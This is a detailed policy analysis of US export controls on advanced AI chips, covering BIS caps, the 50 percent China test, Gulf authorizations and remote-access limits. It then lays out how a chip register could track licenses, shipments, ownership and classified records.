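No seller knows what its competitors have shipped, so BIS would have had to add up each country's chips itself. It would also have had to decide when to count a chip. Suppose two companies each ask to send 30,000 H200s to the same country. Those chips total about 950 million TPP, well over the cap. If BIS counts chips when it licenses them, it can approve only about 19,900 for the second company, even if the first never ships anything. If it counts them when they leave, it can approve both applications but must stop shipments once they reach the cap.

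A recipient could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. The White House also said these small orders would not count toward the country cap, so officials would have had to leave them out of the country's total. A recipient that bought 1,000 H200s from each of two distributors would receive 31.7 million TPP, which is over the yearly limit, but each distributor would know of only 15.8 million. The distributors would have to rely on the buyer to report its other purchases, and BIS could check the buyer's total only by combining both distributors' records.

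The rule also required a certification above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H200s. Buyers can easily avoid a threshold like this if officials apply it to each order separately. A buyer that wanted 20,000 H200s could place four orders of 5,000, each totaling about 79 million TPP.

None of these limits took practical effect. BIS gave up enforcing the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster notes that this left companies unsure about the parts that repeated or reinforced earlier BIS guidance. The November 2026 rule then removed the country tiers and the license exception that contained the 26.9 million allowance. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips and an exception for manufacturing. Chips sold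 in 2025 and 2026 therefore don't count against any national allowance.

Early in 2026 the government drafted another global rule, with duties that depended on the size of the computing cluster. The November rule doesn't use that approach, and A&O Shearman describes it as part of a move from a global framework to narrower controls on particular destinations and uses. Officials could still return to duties based on cluster size, and would then need to add up all the chips at a site, regardless of who supplied them.

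### The 50 percent test for China and Macau

The January 2026 rule on H200s sets a limit based on two running totals. An exporter seeking case-by-case review must certify that its shipments of the chip to China and Macau are no more than 50 percent of the quantity it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), covers the conditions on production capacity, customer screening and testing but does not mention the ratio.

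The exporter gives BIS a figure for US sales up to the application date. Morgan Lewis gives no starting date for the count, so it probably runs from the chip's launch. That would help Nvidia, because it was selling H200s in the United States before the government allowed sales to China.

The same law firm says exporters can measure the share in units or in total performance. Both measures give the same result for a single model, because every chip has the same TPP. They can differ only if BIS treats versions with different TPPs as one product. Under either measure, it would be a mistake to add Nvidia's and AMD's chips together, because one company's large US sales could hide the other's failure to meet the test.

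The condition doesn't guarantee that at least half of a chip's supply stays in the US market, although Morgan Lewis suggests it does. A company that shipped 1,000,000 chips to US customers, 500,000 to China and 2,000,000 to other countries would pass the test, even though US customers got only 29 percent of the chips.

### Shipments or authorizations

Suppose a company has shipped 1,000,000 units of a chip for use in the United States and 400,000 to China. BIS has authorized another 150,000 for China, which the company hasn't shipped yet.

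- By shipments, the share is 400,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 40 percent.
- By authorizations, it is (400,000 + 150,000) ÷ 1,000,000 = 55 percent.

The company meets the condition under the first calculation but not the second. The wording supports the first, because the condition compares chips shipped to China with chips shipped to US customers, and an unused license isn't a shipment.

However, the company can't use its whole license yet, even though it passes at 40 percent. It can ship another 100,000 chips before it reaches 50 percent. To ship the remaining 50,000, it first has to raise its US shipments to 1,100,000. Morgan Lewis advises exporters to keep monitoring the ratio, which implies the limit continues to apply after BIS grants the license.

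A test based on shipments is also weak if BIS applies it only when it reviews an application. Suppose the same company asks to send 100,000 more chips. An officer who adds those to the 400,000 already shipped gets exactly 50 percent and could approve the request. Including its unused authorizations, the company would then have permission to ship another 250,000 chips. If it shipped them all while US sales stayed flat, the share would reach 65 percent. The officer therefore needs the shipment total to apply the test and the unused authorizations to see whether the company could fail it later.

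BIS could check again before each shipment. The independent lab has to confirm in writing that the chips match the application, and the exporter must give BIS that confirmation before the chips leave. If the confirmations state the number of chips, BIS could use them to update the Chinese total and compare it with the latest US figure.

The choice of reading matters a great deal for the licenses BIS had approved by May 2026. If each company's licenses were for a single model, AMD, with at least 225,000 licensed chips, would need US shipments of at least 450,000 before it could export all of them. Nvidia, with at most about 655,000, would need up to about 1.31 million. Outsiders would need unit sales for each model to tell whether the companies have sold that many.

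### Whether an applicant can know its resellers' figures

An applicant knows how many chips it has sold, but it may not know where they ended up. If Nvidia sells chips to a US server builder, some of the servers may go to data centers abroad. In the example above, suppose server builders exported 250,000 of the 1,000,000 chips that Nvidia counted as US sales. Only 750,000 would remain for use in the United States, and the Chinese share would be 53 percent instead of 40 percent.

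Resellers can also increase the number of chips going to China. If a reseller exported another 120,000 chips under its own license, the combined total would be 520,000, or 52 percent of the original 1,000,000. Nvidia would know its own share, 40 percent, and the reseller would have no reason to know Nvidia's figure.

On Morgan Lewis' reading, each exporter compares its Chinese shipments with its own US shipments. This makes the certification easier to complete but could let two companies count the same chips. For example, Nvidia might sell 1,000 chips to a server builder that sells them to a US data center. If both companies count them as US shipments, each can send 500 chips to China, for a combined total equal to the 1,000 the US customer received.

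Nvidia could ask its largest resellers for their figures, or require them by contract. A small reseller would have a harder time getting Nvidia's, which are commercially sensitive. An applicant can probably certify its own sales with confidence but only estimate total sales across the market.

BIS is in a better position to check the Chinese total, because it has every exporter's license and can look up the licensed shipments in AES. Sales within the US are harder for BIS to verify because they require no export filing.

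Customs data may help officials check the US total. The 25 percent duty on these chips has exemptions for imports meant for US data centers, research and several other domestic uses. If importers have to state the model and quantity when they claim an exemption, officials could compare those claims with the sales that exporters report. Officials would also have to subtract the exports recorded in AES, because a company could import chips for US use and later send them abroad.

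### The authorizations for G42 and Humain

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized two AI companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements. This kind of limit doesn't reset each year, so officials need to add up everything each company has received under the authorization.

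The word "equivalent" means they also need a conversion rate. If the measure is TPP and one GB300 counts as one B300 processor, each company can receive 35,000 × 54,000 = 1.89 billion TPP. It could reach that limit with 35,000 B300s, with about 119,000 H200s, or with a mix such as 20,000 B300s and 22,500 B200s. A different measure, such as memory, would change the mix.

Even the 35,000 limit is open to interpretation, because Nvidia also uses "GB300" for a module that combines two B300 processors with a general-purpose processor. If the limit counted modules, it would double to 70,000 processors and 3.78 billion TPP. Commerce's use of the word "chips" suggests individual processors, but any record of deliveries should state which unit it uses.

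On the lower figure, each authorization is about 2.4 times the 790 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole country over three years. The comparison is imperfect because that rule also had separate approvals for large data-center operators, which could have let in more chips.

The companies' reports and the sellers' records are the best sources for checking deliveries. AES alone could show far too few chips, since servers can go straight from Asia to the Gulf. Licenses could also become a poor guide to G42's deliveries. A&O Shearman mentions a July 2026 rule that gave the UAE more favorable treatment. If G42 is one of the preapproved UAE entities that the November rule exempts, it could keep receiving chips without a license. Officials would then have to decide whether those chips count toward the 35,000.

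### The limit on remote access

The 12 million TPP limit in the November 2026 rule applies to computing power that data centers provide to companies from China and the other restricted countries, so a total of chips shipped won't show whether a data center has reached it. A supplier needs a license only if it knows that the data center is or will be over the limit. National Law Review calculates that four racks of 72 B300s would exceed it.

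Officials have to include data centers that share workloads over a network as well as those with a direct physical connection, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing 1,000 H200s between two linked sites. Since TPP measures speed, a company that rents the 1,000 chips for a week appears to count the same as one that rents them for a year.

The law firm Katten refers to computing power for "a" company from a restricted country, while the law firms Morrison Foerster and A&O Shearman refer to "companies". Suppose a data center rents 8 million TPP to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. If BIS combines them, the total is 16 million TPP and the data center's suppliers need a license. If BIS counts each customer separately, neither amount reaches the limit.

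The limit may also miss a company that rents from several operators. A Chinese company could rent 10 million TPP from each of three unconnected operators, for a total of 30 million, or about 1,900 H200s. No operator would exceed 12 million. To detect this, officials would need to add up each customer's rentals, including those below the limit.

BIS applies another 50 percent test under an older rule that doesn't depend on US shipments. According to Holland & Knight, BIS considers chips to be "for" a Chinese company if the company bought them or remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. For example, a Chinese company that rents 250 of the 400 H200s in a data center uses 62.5 percent of its capacity, so on BIS's reading suppliers would need a license even though the rented chips have a combined TPP of only about 4 million.

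BIS claims that this has been the rule all along, and National Law Review dates the underlying restriction to October 2023. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past data centers "contestable". If BIS is right, a historical total for Chinese companies should include chips in data centers that they mostly rented, even if nobody applied for a license. If it's wrong, those chips were lawfully sold to the data centers' owners, and officials should list the Chinese companies only as users.

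Suppliers don't regularly report their customers' total TPP to BIS. If a data center refuses to provide enough information about its customer checks, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the concern. Only the data center sees all its customers, and BIS would have to ask for its customer records to check the calculation.

The exception for commercial recommender systems does require the total. To use the exception, suppliers must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP the customer gets and what checks the supplier has made. However, Katten points out that the rule's introduction seems to require a license for these services after 90 days, which would conflict with the exception.

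Data centers that already exceeded the limit when the rule took effect have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue the service. Their applications could give BIS a useful list of existing arrangements, though it would be incomplete if some operators stop the service or don't apply. The deadline is tight because an ordinary application can take 39 days even without a dispute. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on both the 12 million threshold and the way BIS adds up TPP, so either could change.

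### Monthly reports for five countries

The exporter appears to be responsible for filing the monthly reports on chips for US-headquartered companies in the five countries. A&O Shearman reads the rule this way, as does Katten in the detailed part of its account, though Katten's summary differs. The report is due on the first business day of the month after the transaction. A company that shipped chips on Monday, November 30, would have had to report them the next day.

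There is no cap to enforce with these reports, but BIS could add them up to count the chips US companies have sent to their own data centers in each country since November 19, 2026. For a country total, it would need to add chips sent to other companies under licenses and any sold before the rule. It would also have to allow for shipments already on their way when the rule took effect, which companies had 30 days to complete without a license. An unlicensed delivery to Malaysia in early December therefore isn't necessarily a violation.

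Receiving countries may not be able to check the running total. In December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He wanted the list so officials could create records and monitor whether companies later sent the equipment elsewhere. If Washington provides the names, Malaysian customs could compare them with import declarations and give BIS a second count of the chips that arrived.

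## What the register would hold and how it would add up

To apply these limits, BIS would have to add up licenses, export filings and company reports the same way every time. Researchers have proposed AI chip registries since at least 2023, mostly to catch smugglers. A register that keeps running totals could borrow from those proposals, but it would also have to track how much each license still allows.

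### Licenses, shipments or serial numbers

BIS could build the register with one entry for each license, one for each shipment, or one for each chip.

A license register would be the simplest kind. The China approvals up to May 11, 2026, would take only 21 entries, and BIS already has the data in CUESS. Officials could look up how many chips BIS had authorized for a company and how many a new license would add. They couldn't use it for the 50 percent test for China, because that test compares shipments.

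A shipment register would also record each time chips left for a buyer abroad. AES has most of the data on chips shipped from the United States. BIS would have to get the rest from companies, because chips that go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia need no U.S. export filing. By combining license and shipment records, officials could work out how much of each license remained and how many chips each buyer had received, but not whether the buyer had kept them.

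A serial-number register would track individual chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering each chip at the factory, then logging its owners, declared use and transfers in one database. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this kind of register to the accounting systems for nuclear material and rates it feasible in the near term.

Serial numbers would improve running totals mainly by exposing double counting. Taiwanese and US export records would list the same serial numbers for H200s that travel from Taiwan through the United States to China. Officials could also see whether Nvidia and a server builder had both claimed the same chips as US sales.

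The cost depends mostly on how much companies have to report. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a central registry of exported chips, with owners required to report when they resold, destroyed or lost one. It estimates that a pilot could cost less than $1 million, mainly for setting up the registry, and that a full program with inspections would cost about $11 million a year. The full program would employ three people in a central office and 30 at inspection sites, at about $300,000 each. If the central staff could run the register alone, they would cost about $0.9 million a year, excluding what chip owners would spend on reporting. CNAS made its estimates when it put the stock of exported controlled chips at 1 million, and BIS has since authorized almost that many for China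 alone.

BIS could limit the burden by requiring reports from only a few companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that a minimal registry could start with Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That list would leave a large gap today because it omits AMD, which supplies at least a quarter of the chips BIS approved for China. TSMC could report how many chips it made for AMD, but it wouldn't necessarily know who bought them.

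Exempting small orders would also reduce reporting. CNAS suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips from inspections, as long as they remain a small part of the market. If BIS applied the same exemption to the register, a buyer would need 125 orders to acquire 1,000 chips without a record. Buyers could also spread chips over many sites, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that training a model this way takes more chips than training it in one place. A register covering most chips would therefore be hard to evade. The exemption would probably do little harm to the tracking of large training projects, though it would make the totals slightly too low.

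The best design is probably a shipment register that can also hold serial numbers. BIS could start with the licenses and shipments it already has on record, then require a list of serial numbers with each new shipment after a certain date. Older chips would still count toward the totals. Smugglers can move serial number labels, so the register would need physical checks to confirm that chips are where their owners claim.

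The register would also need an opening balance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes tracking as locating chips at an initial point and then keeping them monitored. For exports, officials could ask the chip companies for their sales by model, buyer and country since October 2022. If BIS skipped this step, every total would have to be labeled with the register's start date, and a company that bought heavily before then would look like a small customer.

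### What one entry contains

Suppose BIS issues license A, which lets Nvidia ship 75,000 H200s to a Chinese parent company. License B lets AMD ship 75,000 MI325Xs to the company's subsidiary. Nvidia then ships 10,000 H200s under license A. (The licenses are invented, but ByteDance and Tencent each got licenses for 150,000 chips in much the same way.) The register could record Nvidia's shipment like this:

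| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What happened | Shipped |
| Event date | When it happened | March 3, 2027 |
| Entry date | When the information reached the register | March 2, 2027 |
| Chip model | The processor, even if it is inside a server | H200 |
| Quantity | Number of chips, or a lowest and highest number | 10,000 |
| Quantity as filed | The number and unit in the original document | 1,250 servers |
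| TPP per chip | The figure from the license application | 15,832 |
| ECCN | The code that applied on the event date | 4A090 |
| License number | The license, exception or notice that allowed the shipment | License A |
| Seller | The exporter, with any distributor listed separately | Nvidia |
| End user | The company that will use the chips | The parent company |
| Corporate parent | The company at the top of the ownership chain | The parent company |
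| Country | Where the chips are going | Mainland China |
| Source | The document behind the entry | AES filing |
| Related entry | An earlier entry that this one changes or uses | The authorization under license A |

The entry date can come before the event date because companies file in AES before licensed goods leave. If a shipment's flight is canceled, staff would keep the original entry and add one that reverses it. They could then reconstruct what the register showed on any past date, which would help if BIS had to explain why it approved a license.

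Recording both the ECCN and the TPP would help with chips like the H20, whose legal status changed. Officials could search by ECCN for chips that were controlled when they shipped, or by TPP for all chips above a given performance level.

The country field should list mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau separately. If companies kept H200s in Hong Kong to satisfy the limits that James describes, a single "China" entry would make it impossible to compare the American and Chinese figures.

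Some proposals would give BIS much of this information directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that sellers identify the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers when they apply for a license. Companies with a good compliance record could earn an exemption if they notified the authorities of every resale or relocation. Officials would have to record an intended transfer as permitted rather than completed, because the buyer might never make it.

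### How each event changes the totals

Each event would change the totals in a particular way:

| Event | Quantity to enter | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized | Chips that a new license permits | Raises the authorized total |
| Amended | The change in a license's quantity | Raises or lowers the authorized total |
| Expired | Chips still unshipped when a license ends | Lowers the number that companies can still ship |
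| Shipped | Chips sent from the United States or a foreign factory to their first destination abroad | Uses up any license and adds to chips abroad |
| Reexported or transferred | Chips that move to another foreign country or user | Moves chips between totals for countries or companies |
| Returned | Chips that come back to the United States | Lowers chips abroad |
| Seized | Chips that authorities take | Lowers the holder's total |
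| Destroyed | Chips that someone scraps abroad | Lowers chips abroad |

With these entries, officials could calculate two basic totals:

Unshipped authorization = authorized − shipped − expired

Chips abroad = shipped − returned − destroyed

"Authorized" includes any amendments. "Shipped" in the first formula means only chips that companies sent under a license, while in the second it also includes chips that needed no license. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 3,000 chips before the November 2026 rule and has since received 2,000 of the 5,000 that its new license allows. Subtracting all 5,000 chips it has received would make the license look fully used, although 3,000 remain. Software should therefore calculate each license's balance separately and then add up the balances.

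A negative balance would be a useful warning. It could mean that an exporter had shipped too many chips, filed the same shipment twice or failed to cancel a filing. It would also appear if a license turned out to be void after some of the chips had shipped.

Licenses for reexports need a separate balance, because they can cover chips that an export license has already authorized. A reexport doesn't change the number of chips abroad, but the calculation for a single country has more parts:

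Chips in a country = shipped in + reexported in − reexported out − returned − destroyed

If a seller ships 10,000 chips to Singapore and the buyer reexports 1,000 to Indonesia, Singapore has 9,000 and Indonesia has 1,000. An official who counted the reexport as a new shipment would get a total of 11,000 chips abroad instead of 10,000.

If Malaysian customs seized chips, for example, staff would subtract them from the owner's holdings but not from the worldwide total, because the chips would still be in Malaysia. If the authorities later destroyed the chips or sent them to the United States, staff would record that as a separate event. If US customs stopped chips before departure, staff would reverse the shipment entry, because the chips would never have gone abroad.

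Records of returned and destroyed chips matter more over time because chips fail. CNAS estimates that about 5 percent of Nvidia A100s in heavily used data centers might fail each year, although it extrapolated this from the manufacturer's specifications and the failure rate of an older chip. At that rate, a buyer keeping 10,000 chips running would need about 500 replacements a year. After three years, sellers would have shipped 11,500 chips, of which 10,000 would still work. If nobody reported the 1,500 failed chips as returned or destroyed, the register would overstate the buyer's computing power by 15 percent.

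The buyer usually knows when a chip fails, but often has little reason to tell BIS. BIS could ask sellers to report the serial numbers of failed chips when they send replacements. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose verifying that chips declared obsolete or broken really go out of use. Without that check, an owner could sell working chips to a smuggler and report them as scrap.

### Two licenses, a replacement and a server shipment

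After Nvidia has shipped 10,000 H200s under license A, suppose BIS issues license C to replace the remaining 65,000. The register would show the following:

| Entry | Event | License | Chips | Total authorized | Total shipped | Unshipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authorized | A | +75,000 | 75,000 | 0 | 75,000 |
| 2 | Authorized | B | +75,000 | 150,000 | 0 | 150,000 |
| 3 | Shipped | A | 10,000 | 150,000 | 10,000 | 140,000 |
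| 4 | Amended | A | −65,000 | 85,000 | 10,000 | 75,000 |
| 5 | Authorized | C | +65,000 | 150,000 | 10,000 | 140,000 |

The quantities printed on the three licenses add up to 215,000 chips, which is 65,000 too many. Entry 4 prevents this overcount by removing the chips from license A that license C now covers. Staff should make entries 4 and 5 together, because anyone who checked the register between the two would see only 75,000 unshipped chips.

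This works only if staff know that license C's quantity excludes the 10,000 chips already shipped, and BIS's rules on replacement licenses don't make clear whether it does. BIS could fix this by adding a field to replacement licenses for the number of chips the exporter may still ship.

Expiration works similarly. Suppose Nvidia ships 40,000 of the 65,000 chips authorized under license C before the license expires. Staff would enter only the remaining 25,000 as expired. The total would then be 150,000 − 50,000 − 25,000 = 75,000 unshipped chips, all under license B.

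The exporter could also cause an error by reporting servers instead of chips. If Nvidia's 10,000 H200s leave in 1,250 eight-chip servers, the export filing may show a quantity of 1,250. An official who mistook this for the number of chips would calculate that 148,750 remained unshipped, 8,750 too many.

The same difference in units appears in news reports. Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025), a Reuters story, says that Nvidia planned to send China 5,000 to 10,000 "chip modules", or about 40,000 to 80,000 H200s. A reader who missed the second figure could think the planned shipment was an eighth of its real size.

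The register should hold both the number of chips and the quantity in the original document. Staff could get the number of chips per server from the model number or the packing list. When they have neither, they could use the price to judge whether each unit contains more than one chip. At $25,000 per chip, Nvidia's shipment would be worth at least $250 million, or at least $200,000 for each of the 1,250 units. That is far too much for a single H200, so software could flag the entry for someone to check.

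### Matching companies and their parents

An official who searched this ledger for the parent company would find licenses A and C but not license B, which names only the subsidiary. The search would return 75,000 authorized chips instead of 150,000. The register therefore needs a separate list of companies that assigns each one a permanent number and records its names and its current and former owners.

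Staff could start by matching companies that have the same registration number or address. If those were missing, software could suggest similar names for a person to review. The two versions of a Tencent subsidiary's name, Oriental Power Holdings and Orient Power Holdings Limited, would be an easy case. Beijing Zitiao Network Technology would be harder because nothing in the name suggests that ByteDance owns it.

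A buyer's ownership can also change after a sale. Suppose a Singapore company receives 2,000 chips in February and is bought by a Chinese company in June. The chips would count toward the total that Chinese companies own in December, but not toward total shipments to Chinese companies, because the Singapore company wasn't Chinese-owned when it received them. If the register recorded the date of the takeover, officials could calculate both totals.

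The hardest cases are companies that hide their owners. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that Nvidia's license applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, two companies that Representative Brian Mast says are fronts for smuggling chips to China. According to the article, New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses and ownership ties to firms under US sanctions. If these allegations are correct, a register that relied on the names in the applications would have attributed the chips to the wrong companies.

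Staff could mark such links as suspected until they had enough evidence to confirm them. Avellar and Grunewald describe platforms that exporters could use to screen buyers by searching corporate filings for hidden ownership. BIS could use similar platforms to fill in the register's parent field. Avellar and Grunewald consider the method useful before a sale but not for ongoing monitoring, so BIS would need another way to learn of later takeovers.

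The register must also avoid counting a chip under every company that handles it. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reports that approved Chinese buyers could buy chips either from Nvidia or through distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. If Lenovo bought 10,000 H200s and sold them to Tencent, a search covering every company involved would find 10,000 chips under each name. The register should list Lenovo as the distributor and, once the chips arrive, count them only under Tencent.

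Lenovo's role could cause the same problem with authorizations. The company told Reuters that it was approved to sell H200s "as part of Nvidia's export license", which suggests that it was using Nvidia's allowance rather than its own. An official who recorded a separate 75,000 for Lenovo would probably be double-counting chips that BIS had authorized for Nvidia's customers. The safest approach is to assign each authorized chip to one license and one end user, and to list the other companies by role. If a license gives several end users a shared quantity, staff should enter it once for the whole group.

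### Late and duplicate reports

Some events will reach the register weeks after they happen. A monthly report of a shipment to Malaysia on December 1, 2026, might not arrive until January 4, 2027. If officials calculated the December 15 total on December 15, they would get a lower number than if they recalculated it after the report arrived.

Every published total should give both the date it covers and the date it was calculated. The House committee's China figures, for example, were already six months old when Congress published them. If the register recorded both event dates and entry dates, officials could reproduce the old total and also give the latest one.

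Officials could use past reporting delays to estimate how many chips are missing from recent counts. Suppose the register showed 40,000 chips for September on October 1, but 44,000 in December. If the counts for other months had grown by about the same percentage, officials could expect the first count for a new month to rise by about 10 percent. This method would work poorly just after a rule change, when companies are still learning what to report.

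Two companies might also report the same shipment, because law firms disagree about who must file the new monthly reports. If they gave the same model, quantity, date and data center, staff could link the reports and count the shipment once. If one listed 800 chips and the other listed 100 servers, software would have to convert the units before matching the reports. When it isn't clear whether two reports describe the same shipment, staff should keep both and show the possible overlap in the total.

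### Giving a range

Officials can carry this uncertainty through the sums by entering a lowest and a highest quantity. Suppose they can't tell whether 1,250 units shipped under license A were single chips or eight-chip servers. They would enter between 1,250 and 10,000 chips. The unshipped authorization would then be between 140,000 chips, if the units were servers, and 148,750, if they were single chips. Once staff found the packing list showing that the units were servers, they could replace the range with 10,000 and record the new source.

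Adding ranges can mislead when there are many entries. If 20 filings each covered either 1,250 or 10,000 chips, depending on the unit used, the total would be between 25,000 and 200,000. If different companies had filed them, they would be unlikely to have all used the same unit, so the true total would probably be somewhere in the middle. If one company had filed all 20, it might well have used the same unit throughout, so both ends of the range would be realistic. Officials should therefore record why a quantity is uncertain as well as how uncertain it is.

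Officials can also account for suspected ownership by reporting a total as a range. If the register showed 150,000 chips for a parent company and its confirmed subsidiaries, and another 6,000 for a company that the parent might secretly own, officials could report 150,000 to 156,000. A licensing officer applying a limit of 155,000 would then know that the decision depended on whether the suspected link was real.

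Smuggling estimates should stay out of the register because they don't describe particular shipments. CNAS's *AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) announced a paper estimating that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Adding that estimate to the register's total for chips abroad would also double count many chips, since one legally shipped to Malaysia and later smuggled to China is already in that total. The total would miss only chips smuggled out of the United States. For a total covering China alone, officials could print the smuggling estimate beside the register's figure and explain how the researchers arrived at it.

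### Converting chips to computing power

Chip models differ in performance, so officials can't convert a mixed total by multiplying it by a single TPP figure. They have to multiply the number of chips of each model by that model's TPP and then add the results:

Total TPP = (chips of model 1 × TPP of model 1) + (chips of model 2 × TPP of model 2) + …

In the invented ledger, licenses A and C cover H200s, at 15,832 TPP each, and license B covers MI325Xs, at 20,919 TPP each.

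| | H200s | MI325Xs | All chips | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 | 2.76 billion |
| Shipped | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.16 billion |
| Unshipped | 65,000 | 75,000 | 140,000 | 2.60 billion |

AMD supplies half of the authorized chips but 57 percent of the authorized computing power. The difference would be larger if the total included Nvidia's newer B300, which has more than three times the TPP of an H200.

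The 879,868 chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 are harder to convert to TPP because, as Business Today notes, the committee's document did not specify the models. The total would be between 13.9 billion TPP, if they were all H200s, and 18.4 billion, if they were all MI325Xs.

The published supplier names narrow that range. Press reports attribute 292,780 of the chips to Nvidia and 225,000 to AMD. If the Nvidia licenses were for H200s and the AMD licenses for MI325Xs, those chips come to about 9.3 billion TPP. The other 362,088 chips have no clearly reported supplier and would add between 5.7 and 7.6 billion. The total is therefore between 15.1 and 16.9 billion TPP, unless some of the licenses were for less powerful chips. BIS could replace this range with an exact figure by checking the model numbers on the 21 applications.

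## Joining classified and unclassified records

These sums are accurate only if staff can see every entry, but some of the evidence about buyers is classified. Suppose the evidence that the parent company secretly owns the company with 6,000 chips is classified as Secret. An official on the unclassified network would then calculate 150,000 chips for the parent, while a colleague on the classified network could calculate 156,000.

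### Impact levels, classification levels and need-to-know

Under a standard called FIPS 199, federal agencies rate each unclassified system low, moderate or high for the harm that each of three security failures could cause: someone reads the data without permission, someone wrongly changes it, or the system stops working. The highest rating normally applies to the whole system and determines which safeguards the agency must adopt from Special Publication 800-53, a catalog that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. In 2025 an executive order required NIST to add guidance to the catalog on installing software updates securely, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

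The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Compliance Application and Reporting System (CARS)* (2025) rates CARS Moderate. CARS is a web application for a different program, which reviews foreign technology in US supply chains, but it relies on CUESS for security, access and data services. The assessment confirms that CUESS follows the fifth revision of NIST's catalog but doesn't give CUESS's rating. A register built on CUESS would probably need at least a Moderate rating too. Protecting the entries from tampering might matter more than keeping them secret, because someone who changed 75,000 chips to 7,500 could lead BIS to approve a license that took a buyer far over a limit.

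The Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009) reproduces President Obama's order defining the classification levels. Officials can classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if its unauthorized release could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security, respectively. The information must also fit one of eight categories, such as intelligence sources, foreign relations, or economic matters related to national security. Classified systems have their own requirements, so a High rating under FIPS 199 doesn't make an unclassified system suitable for Secret data.

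Under the order, officials must presume that unauthorized disclosure of information from foreign governments would damage national security, and must protect that information at least as well as the government that supplied it requires. If Taiwan or Malaysia shared customs declarations in confidence, BIS might have to keep them off its unclassified network, even though the companies' own copies are ordinary business documents. The governments could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance that US officials may treat the records as unclassified.

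Need-to-know rules limit access further. A person with a Secret clearance can read only the Secret files their work requires. BIS applies the same principle to unclassified data in CARS, where companies see only their own submissions and staff access depends on role. Other agencies receive information case by case and must check with BIS before passing it on.

The CARS assessment lists the user IDs, access times and opened files that the system records, but BIS left the box for "queries run" blank. A register should also log queries, because a user could assemble a sensitive total from a series of small searches.

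### When a total is more sensitive than its entries

Section 1.7(e) of the order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the normal standard for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. The Federation of American Scientists describes instructions, issued under an earlier order with the same clause, in which the Chief of Naval Operations told Navy classifiers to pay more attention to such collections.

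Suppose BIS issues twelve licenses for a Gulf company's data centers and none after March. No single license is sensitive, but a list in date order could reveal that US officials began to suspect the company in March. A country's total could also reveal a ceiling that its government and Washington had agreed on in confidence.

Whether the clause covers a plain sum is less clear. A total may appear in no single entry, but anyone with the entries can calculate it, and the clause refers to associations and relationships. *Classification of Compilations of Information* points out that classification has unavoidable drawbacks, so officials should use it only for information that warrants protection and that they can keep from an adversary. By that test, there is little reason to classify the total for China, because Beijing can ask Chinese companies how many H200s they received. The case for classifying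 the Gulf total is stronger because Beijing has less access to the buyers there.

If one delivery to a military contractor makes a country's total sensitive, officials can also classify only that delivery. This wouldn't help with the twelve licenses, where the pattern across them is the sensitive part.

The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal an error, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. If the register showed that BIS had let a buyer exceed a limit, BIS couldn't classify the total to hide the error. It also couldn't classify a total to protect Nvidia's sales figures from AMD, although the confidentiality law could still keep those figures from the public.

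Staff would need to know in advance which totals to protect. An agency can list these in a classification guide, which an official with authority to classify at the highest level in the guide must personally approve. Without a guide, an employee who thought a new total was sensitive would have to protect it and send it to an agency with the authority to classify it. That agency would have 30 days to decide.

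### Moving data between networks

A cross-domain transfer is a controlled movement of data between networks with different classification levels. When data moves up to a classified network, the main danger is malicious software. Agencies can use a one-way link, a device that physically can't send anything back, and scan the files before they enter.

The classified side also can't request missing data over a one-way link, so the sender should include the number of entries and the total number of chips in each batch. For the China licenses up to May 11, 2026, that would be 21 entries and 879,868 chips. If only 20 entries arrived, software on the classified side would detect the gap, and staff could ask BIS to resend the batch.

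Moving data from a classified system to an unclassified one can release classified information along with it. Software can check that a message has the right format, and a person can review what it reveals. A message with only a date, a country and a number is much easier to check than a memo that might mention an intelligence source. If the number itself is classified, someone with authority to declassify it must approve the release. That could be the official who classified it, that official's successor or supervisor, or someone the agency has authorized in writing.

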